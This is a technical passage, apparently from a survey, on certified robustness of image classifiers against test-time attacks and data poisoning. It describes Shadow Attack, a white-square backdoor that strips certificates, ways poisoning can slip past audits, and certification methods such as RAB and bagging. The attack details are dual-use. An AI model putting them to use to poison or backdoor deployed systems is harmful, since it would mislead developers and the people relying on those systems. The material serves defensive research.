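An attacker can deliberately produce wrong labels with true certificates. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, did this by changing test images, without touching the training data. Their Shadow Attack replaces the usual limit on the perturbation's length with penalties on features that make it visible: large shifts in average colour, abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and different changes to the red, green and blue values. The resulting perturbation smoothly lightens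 and darkens the image, and it can look natural even when its Euclidean length is very large.

To get a certificate as well as a wrong label, the attack must move the image deep into the wrong class's region, so it searches for a perturbation that makes the base classifier return the wrong label on 400 noisy copies at once. Ghiasi and colleagues report that the version that changes each colour separately succeeded on every validation image where the smoothed classifier did not abstain.

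| Dataset | σ | Mean radius, natural images | Mean radius, attack images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacker's wrongly labelled images had larger radii than the natural ones at every noise level. A system that treated a large radius as a sign of a trustworthy label would have rated the attacker's images as more trustworthy. At the two higher noise levels on ImageNet, the attacker's images had clearly smaller radii, although the paper's text suggests they were larger everywhere. The attack tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels there, which may have weakened the attack.

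Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that these certificates are technically correct. In one of their examples, the original picture had a certified radius of 0.13 and the mislabelled version 0.24. If the original's label was correct, the two guaranteed regions have different labels and can't overlap, so the attack must have moved the picture by at least 0.37. The original therefore lies outside the region that the new certificate covers. A distance of 0.37 is small for a photograph, since spread evenly over an ImageNet picture of the usual size, it comes to about a quarter of one brightness level out of 255. The actual perturbation was probably much larger.

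The weakness also affects methods other than smoothing, such as CROWN-IBP. This method trains a network so that bounds on its scores, computed layer by layer, stay tight enough to certify predictions. For the smaller CROWN-IBP models on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, about 33% of attack images had a wrong label and a certificate, while 28% of natural images had a correct label and a certificate.

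### A backdoor that removes certificates

In offline certification, a developer runs the certifier on a held-out test set before release and reports the share of predictions it can certify. In online certification, the certifier runs on every input while the system is in use. If it can't certify the prediction for an input, the system abstains and hands the input to a fallback, such as a simpler model or a person.

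The offline share is an estimate. With 10,000 test inputs, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts it within 1.4 percentage points of the true share with 95% confidence. But the bound applies to inputs in use only if they come from the same distribution as the test inputs. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) built a poisoning attack that violates this condition.

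The attacker adds training images equal in number to 1% of the clean data. Each has a random label and a trigger, a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the upper left corner. The network can't learn a consistent label for images with the square, so its scores for the different labels end up close together on those images. The certifiers in these experiments compute the lowest possible score of the predicted label and the highest possible score of each other label when every pixel value may change by up to ε. They issue a certificate only if the predicted label's lowest score is above the highest scores of all the others, which is usually not the case when the scores are close together.

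Lorenz and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with three methods: ordinary training, adversarial training, and provable training with CROWN-IBP. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 98% and 99% for all three. The table gives the share of predictions with a certificate, including wrong predictions, which certified accuracy excludes.

| Training method and ε | Clean images, no attack | Clean images, poisoned model | Trigger images, no attack | Trigger images, poisoned model |
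| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, 0.02 | 87.5% | 86.6% | 88.3% | 15.6% |
| Adversarial, 0.02 | 92.1% | 91.5% | 92.3% | 15.7% |
| Provable, 0.02 | 97.3% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| Provable, 0.05 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 93.6% |

In the first three rows, a developer who certified the poisoned model offline would have noticed almost nothing, while most trigger images lost their certificates. The trigger is far outside the distances that the certificates cover. The corners of MNIST images are normally black, so the white square changes those pixel values by 1.0, which is twenty times the largest ε in the table.

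In the last row, 93.6% of trigger images kept a certificate, but accuracy on trigger images, averaged over the provably trained models, was 8.8%, about what random guessing would give. The model must therefore have returned wrong labels with valid certificates for a large share of these images. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that provable training rewards wide gaps between the scores so heavily that, without meaningful labels to learn, the network scores an arbitrary label far above the others. They treat this as an exception to the attack's success because the model doesn't abstain. For a user who takes a certificate as a sign of a correct label, a certified wrong label is worse than an abstention, because the image is never sent to the fallback.

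The paper's abstract reports a fall of up to 95 percentage points from poisoning 1% of the data, but that figure comes from a different attack, in which the attacker trains the model and supplies it to the victim. With poisoned data alone, the largest fall in the MNIST results is 77 points. For ordinary training at ε = 0.02 with 1% poison, the paper also gives two different shares for trigger images, 15.6% in one place and 3.5% in another, though certification collapsed by either figure.

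The attack in which the attacker trains the model also shows that certificates can disappear while labels stay correct. Lorenz and colleagues added a term to the training loss to keep labels right on trigger images. Accuracy on those images was 98.6%, and 95.7% of predictions could still be certified at ε = 0.01, but none could at ε = 0.05. This attack requires control over training, which data poisoning doesn't provide.

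On a benchmark of German traffic signs, with provable training and ε = 0.005, poisoning 1% of the data cut the certified share of trigger images from 83.0% to 40.8%. The certified share of clean images fell by one percentage point. With the other two training methods, the share for clean images fell by six to eight points, which would make the attack easier to notice.

### Abstention as the attacker's aim

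Online certification avoids the misleading estimate because it checks each prediction separately. But if the system abstains whenever a check fails, an attacker who can make checks fail can prevent the system from using the model's predictions.

With ordinary training and ε = 0.02, a system that checked every MNIST image would send about 12% of trigger images to the fallback before the attack and 84% afterwards. If the fallback is a person, they would have seven times as many trigger images to review. The effect on the whole system depends on how many inputs have the trigger. If a tenth do, the overall abstention rate rises from 12% to about 21%.

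Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that scans submissions for malware and sends uncertified cases to human reviewers. An attacker who puts the trigger into a widely used software library could flood the reviewers with harmless apps. They conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, since tests on clean data will underestimate how often the system needs it.

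Known defences against backdoors helped little. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small pattern that pushes every image towards one label, found nothing because this backdoor has no target label. Removing the three quarters of neurons in one layer that were least active on clean images raised the certified share on trigger images from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% on clean images.

In these experiments, Lorenz and colleagues tested two certifiers that compute bounds on scores, auto_LiRPA and DeepPoly, but not randomized smoothing. They say only that similar backdoors are likely to work against smoothing. This is plausible because a network that labels trigger images inconsistently would probably also give different labels to noisy copies of the same image. The backdoored denoiser of Li and colleagues is more direct evidence, since it removed most certificates from trigger images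 in a smoothing pipeline, although it worked differently.

Online certification is also slow with smoothing. In Cohen and colleagues' 2019 experiments, CERTIFY took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. PREDICT with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but it returns no radius. A developer who doesn't have time to run CERTIFY on every input has only the offline estimate.

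### What an auditor would see

Suppose an auditor receives a poisoned CIFAR-10 model and certifies all 10,000 test images, 1,000 from each class. The table shows how much PACD's damage would change each average if nothing else changed. The figures come from the attacks on the ship class and on single bird images.

| Attack | Overall ACR | ACR of the class | Radius of the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
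| Whole ship class | −0.046 | −0.462 | varies by image |
| One bird picture | −0.00004 | −0.0004 | −0.37 |

A change of 0.046 in the overall ACR is smaller than the difference between published results for the same method. Zhai et al. and Sun et al. report ACRs that are 0.07 apart for Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. The same damage would be even harder to notice with more classes. If it affected one class of a hundred, it would lower the overall ACR by 0.005.

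Reporting ACR separately for each class would make the attack's effect on ships obvious. The five clean networks of Mehra and colleagues had a spread of about 0.05 around their mean ACR for ships, so the drop was roughly nine times the normal variation between training runs. The auditor would still need to know roughly what ACR to expect for ships, because classes differ in difficulty. A low ACR could also have an innocent cause, such as bad photographs in the training set.

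The best baseline is several models trained in the same way on data that the developer has reason to believe is clean, and certified on the same trusted test images. A developer with enough clean data to train these models might not need the suspect data, but an older version of the dataset, from before the latest round of scraping, could serve as the clean data.

Neither check is likely to find an attack on a single image. An auditor who certifies a random 500 of the 10,000 test images has only a 5% chance of including the target. In a real attack, the target might be an image that only the attacker has. Comparing each image's radius against a baseline could reveal the attack, but only if the auditor has the target image and knows how much its radius varies between clean training runs.

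*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* shows that an average can hide such cases. The auditor inserts special examples, called canaries, into the training data and later checks how robust the model is on them. When canaries made up 1% of the training data and the model used randomized smoothing, the mean radius was 0.449 for regular examples and 0.061 for canaries, while overall robust accuracy changed only modestly. If canaries also made up 1% of the examples in an average, they would lower the mean radius by just 0.004. Every certificate held up under targeted attacks, none of which succeeded within a positive certified radius.

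### Whether certificates are worth having

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure. They say a certificate gives a lower limit on the distance to the nearest input with a different label. If the input is already an adversarial example, that nearest input may have the correct label. Like Sun and colleagues, they describe a classifier that ignores its input. Theirs returns one fixed label 75% of the time, so smoothing would certify all its predictions with a radius of 0.67σ.

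An attack can be small by one measure of distance and large by another. On a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker can reach a Euclidean distance of 0.5 by changing every pixel value by 2.3/255, which is hard to see. An attacker who can read the radii knows not to search within them. Someone who has poisoned the data could also use the radii to see which targets the poison has reached.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends certification as a way out of the endless contest between attacks and defences. It proves a bound for offline certification. Suppose a model labels 60% of inputs correctly and can be certified on them at a distance of 0.25. Then an attacker limited to changes of that size cannot push its accuracy below 60% on inputs from the same distribution, as long as the changes don't alter an input's true class.

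The two papers reach different conclusions about online certification because only one assumes a limit on the attacker's changes. Mangal and colleagues prove that an input with a certificate is not an adversarial example, provided the attacker's changes are no larger than the certified distance. The original input then lies within that distance and must have the same label, so the attack has not changed the label. Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that a certificate gives no information on whether someone has attacked the input. They accept the argument by Mangal and colleagues when such a limit is known, but doubt that real attackers respect it. Shadow Attack and the white square both exceeded it.

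They disagree more about missing certificates. Cullen and colleagues consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable information a practitioner can act on. Mangal and colleagues say that a failed check comes with no guarantee, and that attackers can provoke failures to make a model less useful. The backdoor experiments support Mangal and colleagues, since a small white square made most checks fail.

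Cullen and colleagues have good reason to warn against reading a certificate as a sign that an input is safe or a label is right. Their further claim, that certificates may make systems less secure, is less well supported. It rests partly on attackers having access to the radii, which a developer can keep private, and partly on users becoming complacent. The paper includes no study of people who dropped other protections because a model had certificates.

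PACD supports the defence of certification in one respect. A ship class with fragile predictions is a problem whether or not anyone certifies it, and the small radii make the damage measurable. If the test data are trustworthy, the bound of Mangal and colleagues also still applies to the poisoned model and gives a lower but accurate number. But both papers' theorems treat the trained model as fixed. A guarantee against poisoning needs a proof that also allows the training data to vary, which is the aim of *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) and *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026).

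## What a certificate covering poisoning must state and assume

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) lets the training data vary by treating training and prediction as one function. The function takes a training set and a test input, trains a model on the set, and returns the model's label for the input. For the smoothed classifier g_D trained on D, this function is F(D, x) = g_D(x).

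They then set two limits. The attacker can turn the training set D into any set D′ at a distance of at most ε, and the test input x into any x′ at a distance of at most ε′. A prediction earns a certificate if

F(D′, x′) = y for every such D′ and x′

where y is the correct label. In use, y has to be the label that the developer's model returns.

### Three guarantees

A certificate of this kind can promise three different things about a label c:

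- Label guarantee: c survives poisoning. F(D′, x) = c for every permitted D′.
- Joint guarantee: c survives poisoning and a perturbation of the test input together. F(D′, x′) = c for every permitted D′ and every x′ within r of x.
- Radius guarantee: poisoning cannot reduce the certified radius by more than a stated amount Δ. R(D′, x) ≥ R(D, x) − Δ for every permitted D′, where R(D, x) is the certified radius of label c at x after training on D.

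The label guarantee allows almost any loss of radius. In the one-dimensional example, the negative test point at 0.5 kept its label when ε was 0.9, but its radius fell to 0.05. The guarantee does limit backdoors, because the poisoned model returns the same label as a clean model would for an image that already contains a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the remaining assumption that the trigger doesn't fool a model trained on clean data.

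The joint guarantee says that the true distance to a change of label is at least r for every permitted training set, but it doesn't limit how much the certified radius can shrink. Suppose clean training produces the earlier base classifier, which returns A for every number below 1. When σ is 1, its certified radius and true distance at the input 0 are both 1.0. Suppose also that the attacker has only one possible poisoned dataset, and that training on it produces a base classifier that returns A only between −1.06 and 1.06. The smoothed label is still A out to about 1.01, so the joint guarantee holds for any r below 1.0. But pA at 0 is now 0.711, and the certified radius has fallen to 0.56.

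The radius guarantee is stronger, because if c has a certified radius of at least R − Δ after every permitted poisoning, the joint guarantee also holds at that distance. To establish the radius guarantee, the developer has to prove a lower bound on pA. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, for example, the radius is 1.16. To guarantee that poisoning shrinks it by at most 0.5, the proof must show that pA stays above 0.91 for every permitted training set.

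*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) gives a general form for such a statement, which is that a property P holds for the trained weights after any permitted change to the data. The paper's worked example of P is a correct prediction, but P could also be that the base classifier predicts c for at least 91% of noisy copies.

A certificate should also state whether it holds for each input or only on average. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the thousands of noisy copies in a smoothing certificate with a test that needs much less computation. The method guarantees that, on average, at most a share α of inputs pass the test with an altered label. With α = 5% and ten equally common classes, all of those failures could fall in one class, such as ships, and half of that class would then pass with an altered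 label. The method covers only test-time perturbations, but an average guarantee for poisoning would be especially weak against an attack like PACD, which targets one class.

### The clean data that nobody has

FullCert measures the poison budget from the training set that the developer holds. If an attacker has already changed it, the developer holds a poisoned set H instead of the clean set D. The developer wants to know whether F(H, x) = F(D, x), but can only work out what happens for datasets near H.

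This is enough if D is one of those datasets. Suppose the attacker could change at most 100 images, each by at most 0.03 per pixel value. Changing the same images back by the same amounts would turn H into D. A certificate for all such changes to H therefore covers D, even though the developer doesn't know which images the attacker chose.

Zargarbashi and colleagues call the set that a defender has to cover the inverse ball. They define it for test inputs, but the idea carries over to datasets. It matches the attacker's own set only if every permitted change can be undone within the same budget:

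| What the attacker may do to the clean data | What the certificate must cover, starting from the held data |
| --- | --- |
| Change up to n examples by at most ε each | The same |
| Replace up to n examples or labels with anything | The same |
| Insert up to n examples | Deleting up to n examples |
| Delete up to n examples | Inserting up to n examples of any kind |

An attacker who can only add pictures to a scraped collection makes H larger than D. A developer who proves that 100 further insertions would not change the label therefore learns nothing about D. Sosnin and colleagues define a separate budget for removals, mainly to study what happens when people ask a company to delete their data. A developer whose collection contains an attacker's insertions needs that budget too. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoids the problem with a symmetric budget that counts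 insertions and deletions together.

Stating the attacker's budget as a percentage can accidentally break the symmetry. If an attacker deletes 1% of 50,000 images, 49,500 are left. A certificate for inserting up to 1% of the held data then covers only 495 insertions, but restoring D takes 500.

Even with a symmetric budget, the radius guarantee needs an upper limit on the clean radius. Swapping D and H preserves an equality between labels but reverses an inequality between radii. A proof that no permitted change to H lowers the radius by more than Δ shows that the clean radius was at least R(H, x) − Δ, but the developer wants to know how much larger it could have been. In the one-dimensional example with ε = 0.4, the poisoned threshold is 0.8, and the negative test point at 0.5 has a radius of 0.3. The clean threshold could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.0, so the clean radius was between 0.1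 and 0.5. The upper limit of 0.5 shows that the poison may have reduced the radius by as much as 0.2.

### Integrity and availability

A joint certificate protects integrity. If the attack stays within the budget, a certified label is the one that clean training would have given, apart from any stated error rate. The certificate doesn't protect availability, because the developer computes it from H, which the attacker has influenced.

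In the one-dimensional example, a developer who assumes ε = 0.4 knows that the threshold could be off by 0.2 in either direction. The joint radius is therefore the ordinary radius minus 0.2.

| Negative test point | Joint radius, clean data | Joint radius, poisoned data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | none |

Both labels are still correct after poisoning, but at 0.7 the developer can no longer rule out that clean training would have given a different label, and so has to abstain. Shifting the negative training points by 0.2 is enough to remove this certificate, while changing the label would take a shift of 0.6.

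In general, a certificate with a symmetric budget is guaranteed to survive an attack that uses the whole budget only if the label on clean data could withstand twice that budget. (The 2ε rule for adversarial training holds for the same reason.) An attacker who wants the model to abstain, as with the white-square backdoor, therefore needs less poison than one who wants wrong labels.

A certificate can also be missing when there has been no attack. FullCert and Abstract Gradient Training are sound but incomplete, meaning they never certify an unsafe prediction but may fail to certify a safe one.

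### Assumptions about the attacker

Most budgets limit how many examples the attacker can change, but they may count changes differently. Levine and Feizi count each changed example twice, as one deletion and one insertion. By that count, PACD's attack, which changes about 4,500 ship images, would need a budget of about 9,000. The attack on a single bird picture, which changes 500 examples, would need 1,000.

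Even a tiny share of a web-scale dataset is a lot of images. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million web images, by buying expired domains that the dataset points to. According to *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), traditional budgets can never offer meaningful protection against an unlimited number of poisons. It uses the examples' timestamps instead, which presumably means trusting that the attacker can't forge them.

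Anyone who buys an expired domain can put any picture at the listed address, so this attack can also exceed a limit on the size of each change. A single change beyond the limit can do as much damage as many small ones. In the one-dimensional example with 100 negative training points, moving one point by 40 shifts the threshold as far as moving all 100 by 0.4.

Inspecting the training data doesn't limit the size of poisoning changes either. Han and colleagues report that 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons with altered features and correct labels. The Shadow Attack of Ghiasi and colleagues showed that a change to a test image can be very large in Euclidean length and still look natural.

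The certificate must also state whether the size limit applies to each image or to all the changed images together. A change of 0.03 in every pixel value has a Euclidean length of 1.66 for one CIFAR-10 image and about 112 for 4,500 images together. *RAB* (2020) adds noise to the whole training set, so its certificate has to cover the larger length.

A certificate must also list the kinds of change it covers. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* sets separate limits on the number of training examples changed, the change to their features, the change to their labels, and the change to the test input. It assumes that the attacker neither inserts nor deletes examples, so its certificate does not cover someone who uploads a new picture to a site scraped for training data.

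Knowing that some of the data are clean makes certification easier. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) treats the clean part as fixed and applies the attacker's budget only to the rest. If the attacker poisoned the "clean" part, the certificate doesn't cover the attack.

### Assumptions about training

The function F includes the training procedure, so a certificate for one procedure doesn't cover another. Sosnin and colleagues assume that the order of the data, the initial weights and settings such as the learning rate are the same with and without poison. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) also defines its certificate for a given training algorithm and given initial weights.

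*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) describes an attack that breaks this assumption by changing only the order of the training examples. One ordering pattern lowered test accuracy by about 80 percentage points in one setting, but by only about 2 in another.

Ordinary code can also break the assumption. Levine and Feizi split the data into parts and train a separate classifier on each, so that one inserted poisoned image can affect only one classifier. If they assigned images by their position in a list, inserting one at the front would shift all the others and could change every part. So they assign each image using a number computed from that image alone. They also sort the images within each part and fix the random seed.

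Other methods rely on random draws that the attacker can't predict. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models, each on 100 images drawn at random from 50,000. If an attacker poisons ten images without knowing the draws, the poisons end up in the training sets of about 20 models. An attacker who knows the draws in advance can poison the ten images drawn most often, which would typically reach about 90 models. The developer therefore has to make the draws after the data are final. Zargarbashi and colleagues make a similar assumption at test time. With fresh noise for every query, no seed has to stay secret permanently.

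The random number generator also has to be sound. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* describes attacks that change a single bit in some of the 64-bit numbers used to generate CERTIFY's noise. One version made all the noise positive. Among the CIFAR-10 images that kept their label, it more than doubled the certified radius for 18% and multiplied one radius by 81. The standard tests from NIST, the US standards agency, failed to detect the attacks when run with default settings.

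Pretrained components bring in data that the budget may not count. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, clean the training images with an off-the-shelf diffusion model before training. Their certificate compares training on clean data with training on poisoned data, using the same diffusion model for both. If someone has tampered with that model, the comparison is still valid, but both predicted labels come from a compromised pipeline. Li and colleagues showed with a backdoored denoiser that tests on clean images may not reveal the tampering. If the attacker's images are in the training data of both the diffusion model and the classifier, the budget has to cover both datasets.

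Choosing σ is also part of training. Suppose a developer tries σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.50 on images set aside from a scraped collection, and keeps the value with the higher ACR. If the two averages are 0.52 and 0.53, a poison that moves one of them by 0.02 can reverse the choice. This changes the noise level used for the whole training set, and a certificate for a fixed σ doesn't cover that change. The developer can address this by fixing σ in advance, including the selection step in F, or choosing σ on clean images.

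Clean images are harder to get than many methods assume. FullCert's experiments pretrain some models on 100 unperturbed samples, and many poison detectors compare the data with a small clean set. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) found that a single poisoned example in that clean set could make one detector perform worse than random guessing.

### What a developer can check

| Assumption | What the developer can check | What the developer has to trust |
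| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of changed examples | How many examples came from each source | That one attacker doesn't control many sources |
| Size of each change | That all values are in the valid range | How far each example is from an original nobody has |
| Kinds of change | Differences from an archived copy | That the archived copy is clean |
| Training procedure | Whether a rerun with the same seed and order gives the same weights | The software and hardware |
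| Random draws | That they came after the data were final | The random number generator |
| Pretrained parts | That the file is the one the publisher released | The publisher and its training data |
| Data for choosing settings | That nobody used them in training | Where they came from |

The developer can check most of what happens in-house, but the limits on the attacker are mostly guesses. The valid range for pixel values limits the change to a CIFAR-10 image to a length of 55, which is far more than any useful budget. Han and colleagues assume the defender does not know how many examples the attacker changed, by how much, or with which attack.

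A developer can publish certificates for many budgets instead of guessing one. For each prediction, the *f-Divergences* framework defines a robustness region containing every combination of its four limits under which the label stays the same. Readers can then apply whichever budget they find plausible.

### What a trusted validation set buys

Trusted validation images are useful even without a poison budget. Suppose CERTIFY gives 400 of 500 such images the right label and a radius of at least 0.25. By Hoeffding's inequality, the same holds for at least 74.5% of images from that distribution, with 95% confidence, whatever happened to the training data. This requires only that the developer kept the 500 images out of training and selection. If earlier models trained on trusted data reached 90%, the drop to 80% also reveals a loss of radius.

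A few contaminated images have little effect on this use, whereas a single poison defeated the detector. At σ = 0.25, no radius can exceed 0.95, so one contaminated image among 500 changes the ACR by at most 0.002.

But a normal result doesn't prove that the training data were clean. Han and colleagues note that a targeted attack affects only one input, and that clean test data don't contain a backdoor's trigger. If none of 500 validation images had lost any radius, up to 0.6% of all images could still have lost some, at 95% confidence. The validation set gives no such limit for images with a trigger.

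A dataset can also contain poison that doesn't affect the model the developer tests. The poisons that Mehra and colleagues made for standard training barely changed the accuracy of models trained with Gaussian noise. A developer who validated one of those models could conclude that the dataset was clean and share it. Anyone who then trained on it without noise would get a model that labels almost no ships correctly.

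## How far existing methods certify against poisoning

The smoothing theorem works for any input that is a list of numbers, including a training set. *RAB* therefore adds noise to the whole training set and certifies a prediction against changes to it. Other methods limit how many models a poison can affect, or track every possible effect of the poison through training. None of these methods yet gives a useful guarantee against the changes that PACD makes.

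### Noise on the training set

In *RAB*, the developer makes many copies of the training set, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every pixel in each copy, and trains one network per copy. The networks vote on the test image. Here pA is the probability that a network trained on a noisy copy gives the image the most common label, and pB is the probability that it gives the second most common label.

Let δᵢ be the attacker's change to training image i, and let ΔD be the list of all these changes. Its length, ‖ΔD‖, is the square root of the sum of all the ‖δᵢ‖². The label stays the same as long as

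‖ΔD‖ < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

This is Cohen and colleagues' formula, applied to the training set instead of the image. With σ = 1 and 99% of the networks in agreement, the limit is 2.33. The attacker could change one image by 2.33, or 100 images by 0.23 each, without changing the predicted label.

This label guarantee compares two training sets with the same labels, including any that the attacker has altered, so it doesn't cover label changes. This limitation doesn't matter for clean-label poisons like PACD's, which leave labels unchanged.

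For each network, *RAB* also adds a fixed noise pattern to the test image, so that the image looks more like the noisy images the network trained on. The developer computes this pattern from the trained network, so it doesn't protect against changes to the test image.

The paper's more general Theorem 1 does allow changes to the training data and the test image together. For Gaussian noise, the joint certificate is easy to work out from it. Suppose the developer adds independent noise with the same σ to the training data and the test image. The two together form one long input with equal noise on every number. If the attacker changes the image by δ, the total change has length √(‖δ‖² + ‖ΔD‖²). Writing R for the right-hand side of the formula above, with pA and pB now measured under both kinds of noise, the label stays the same as long as

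‖δ‖ < √(R² − ‖ΔD‖²)

For example, if R is 1.0 and the poison has length 0.6, the label is still safe against any change shorter than 0.8 to the test image.

The certified radius can shrink by more than that. Salman and colleagues proved that Φ⁻¹ of a label's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The same limit holds for distances between training sets, so R can fall by at most ‖ΔD‖ (it is 1-Lipschitz). In the example, a developer who certifies the poisoned model may find a radius of only 0.4, although the label is safe out to 0.8.

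The same rule gives an upper bound on the radius before the attack. If a developer finds a radius of 0.4 and assumes that the poison is no longer than 0.6, they can conclude that the clean radius was at most 1.0. This joint certificate therefore gives the label, joint and radius guarantees.

However, each vote now requires a training run, so developers can collect far fewer votes than the 100,000 that CERTIFY normally uses, which keeps R small. With 1,000 networks and α = 0.001, R can't exceed 2.46σ even if every network predicts the same class. Training 10,000 networks raises the limit only to 3.20σ. *RAB* avoids sampling for one simple type of model, the nearest-neighbour classifier, by replacing the repeated training with an exact calculation.

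### Bagging and partition ensembles

Bagging protects a prediction by training many models on samples so small that most contain no poisoned examples. The developer draws these samples, called bags, at random from the training set, trains a model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote.

If 1% of the training examples are poisoned, a bag of k examples drawn with replacement contains no poison with probability 0.99ᵏ. This probability is 0.37 for a bag of 100 and 0.82 for a bag of 20.

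The certificate assumes the worst about every other bag, namely that a single poison lets the attacker choose the model's vote. Each such vote could move from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two votes. The leading label is therefore safe if its share of the votes exceeds the runner-up's by more than twice the probability that a bag contains poison. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, by Rose and Oprea (October 2026), derives this condition as a special case of its own certificate. With 1% poisons it gives:

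| Bag size | Chance that a bag is clean | Lead needed over the runner-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.82 | 36 percentage points |
| 50 | 0.61 | 79 points |
| 68 | 0.50 | 99 points |
| 100 | 0.37 | impossible |

With bags of more than 68 examples, this method can't certify anything against 1% poisoning, even if all the models agree. Smaller bags make certification possible, but the models trained on them are less accurate and less likely to agree.

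Each model in a partition ensemble, such as Levine and Feizi's, trains on its own part of the data, so inserting or deleting an example affects one model and changing an example affects at most two. If the attacker can affect r models, the leading label is safe when it is more than 2r votes ahead. This guarantee involves no sampling, so it has no error rate.

Bagging and partition ensembles certify against attackers who can change a poisoned example in any way, including its label. Neither certifies against changes to the test image, because each vote comes from an ordinary network that a small perturbation may fool.

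Adding noise to the test image can fix this. Suppose the developer randomly picks a bag of 20 training images and a noisy copy of the test image for each vote, with σ = 0.5. If 99% of the votes go to "ship", the certified radius is 1.16. Poisoning 1% of the data can change at most 18% of the votes, so pA stays above 0.80 and the radius stays above 0.43. This guarantee holds however much the attacker changes each poisoned image.

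The same argument works for partition ensembles if we replace the 18% with r divided by the number of models. Rose and Oprea give a sharper bound for these ensembles and credit it to *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*. They note that the developer has to train the models only once and can then use them for any number of certificates.

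### Sampling and noise together

Bagging doesn't account for how much the attacker changes each example, and *RAB* doesn't use the fact that few poisons would end up in a small sample. Rose and Oprea combine the two methods. The developer draws a bag, adds noise to its images, optionally replaces some of its labels at random, and trains a model. At prediction time, the developer can also add noise to the test image.

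Of the four limits in their certificate, write m for the one on the number of poisoned examples, ε_f for the one on the change to each example's features, and ε_te for the one on the change to the test image. With Gaussian noise and Euclidean distances, and without label changes, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The number of poisons s in a bag of k examples follows a binomial distribution with probability m/n, where n is the size of the training set.
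2. A bag with s poisons differs from the clean version of the same bag by at most ε_f√s. If the attacker may also change the test image, the total is √(ε_f²s + ε_te²).
3. Dividing this length by σ shows how well the noise hides the change. For two Gaussian clouds whose centres are r standard deviations apart, the probability of any outcome differs by at most 2Φ(r/2) − 1.
4. Averaging these differences over the binomial distribution gives a limit on how much any label's share of the votes can change.

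The last step, the binomial mixture bound, makes the problem manageable because the number of poisons in a bag can take only k + 1 values, while a training set has an enormous number of possible bags.

As an example, take bags of 100, 1% poisons, σ = 0.5 and no changes to labels or to the test image. The formula gives:

| Largest change to each image | Largest change in a vote share | Lead needed over the runner-up |
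| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 29 points | 58 points |
| 1.0 | 48 points | 96 points |
| 2.0 | 62 points | impossible |
| unlimited | 63 points | impossible |

The lead needed is again twice the largest change in a vote share. Rose and Oprea use a family of such measures, called f-divergences, which can certify some predictions with a smaller lead. But their experiments show the same pattern. On MNIST, they could certify against many more poisons than bagging alone when each change was limited to a length of 1. With a limit of 2, the advantage almost disappeared, because noise with σ = 0.5 hardly hides a change of that size.

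### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Rose and Oprea tested backdoor attacks on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets and on a pair of classes from each. The attacker could change each poisoned training image and the test image by a length of 1 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

On the pair of digits 1 and 7, the method certified more than 45% of test images against poisoning of 2% of the training set, while *RAB* certified essentially none beyond 0.5%. The size of the poison explains the difference. At 2%, about 260 of the 13,007 training images are poisoned, and the poison has a total length of up to 16. A bag of 100 training images contains only about two poisoned ones, so the poison in it has a total length of about 1.4.

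Shorter training can't explain the result for the *RAB* networks in this comparison, which trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data) against 200 for the others. With 10,000 networks and the largest noise level used, σ = 1, *RAB* can't certify more than 3.2 however well its networks are trained, and at 0.5% the poison can already have a length of 8.

The 45% is no better than the accuracy of a classifier that returns "1" for every image, which is immune to poisoning and right about half the time on this pair of digits. Sampling greatly improves on noise alone, but a developer would want a much higher figure before relying on the method.

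Several other findings show when the extra noise is worthwhile:

- Without any poison, bagging alone was always more accurate, since noise makes the images harder to learn.
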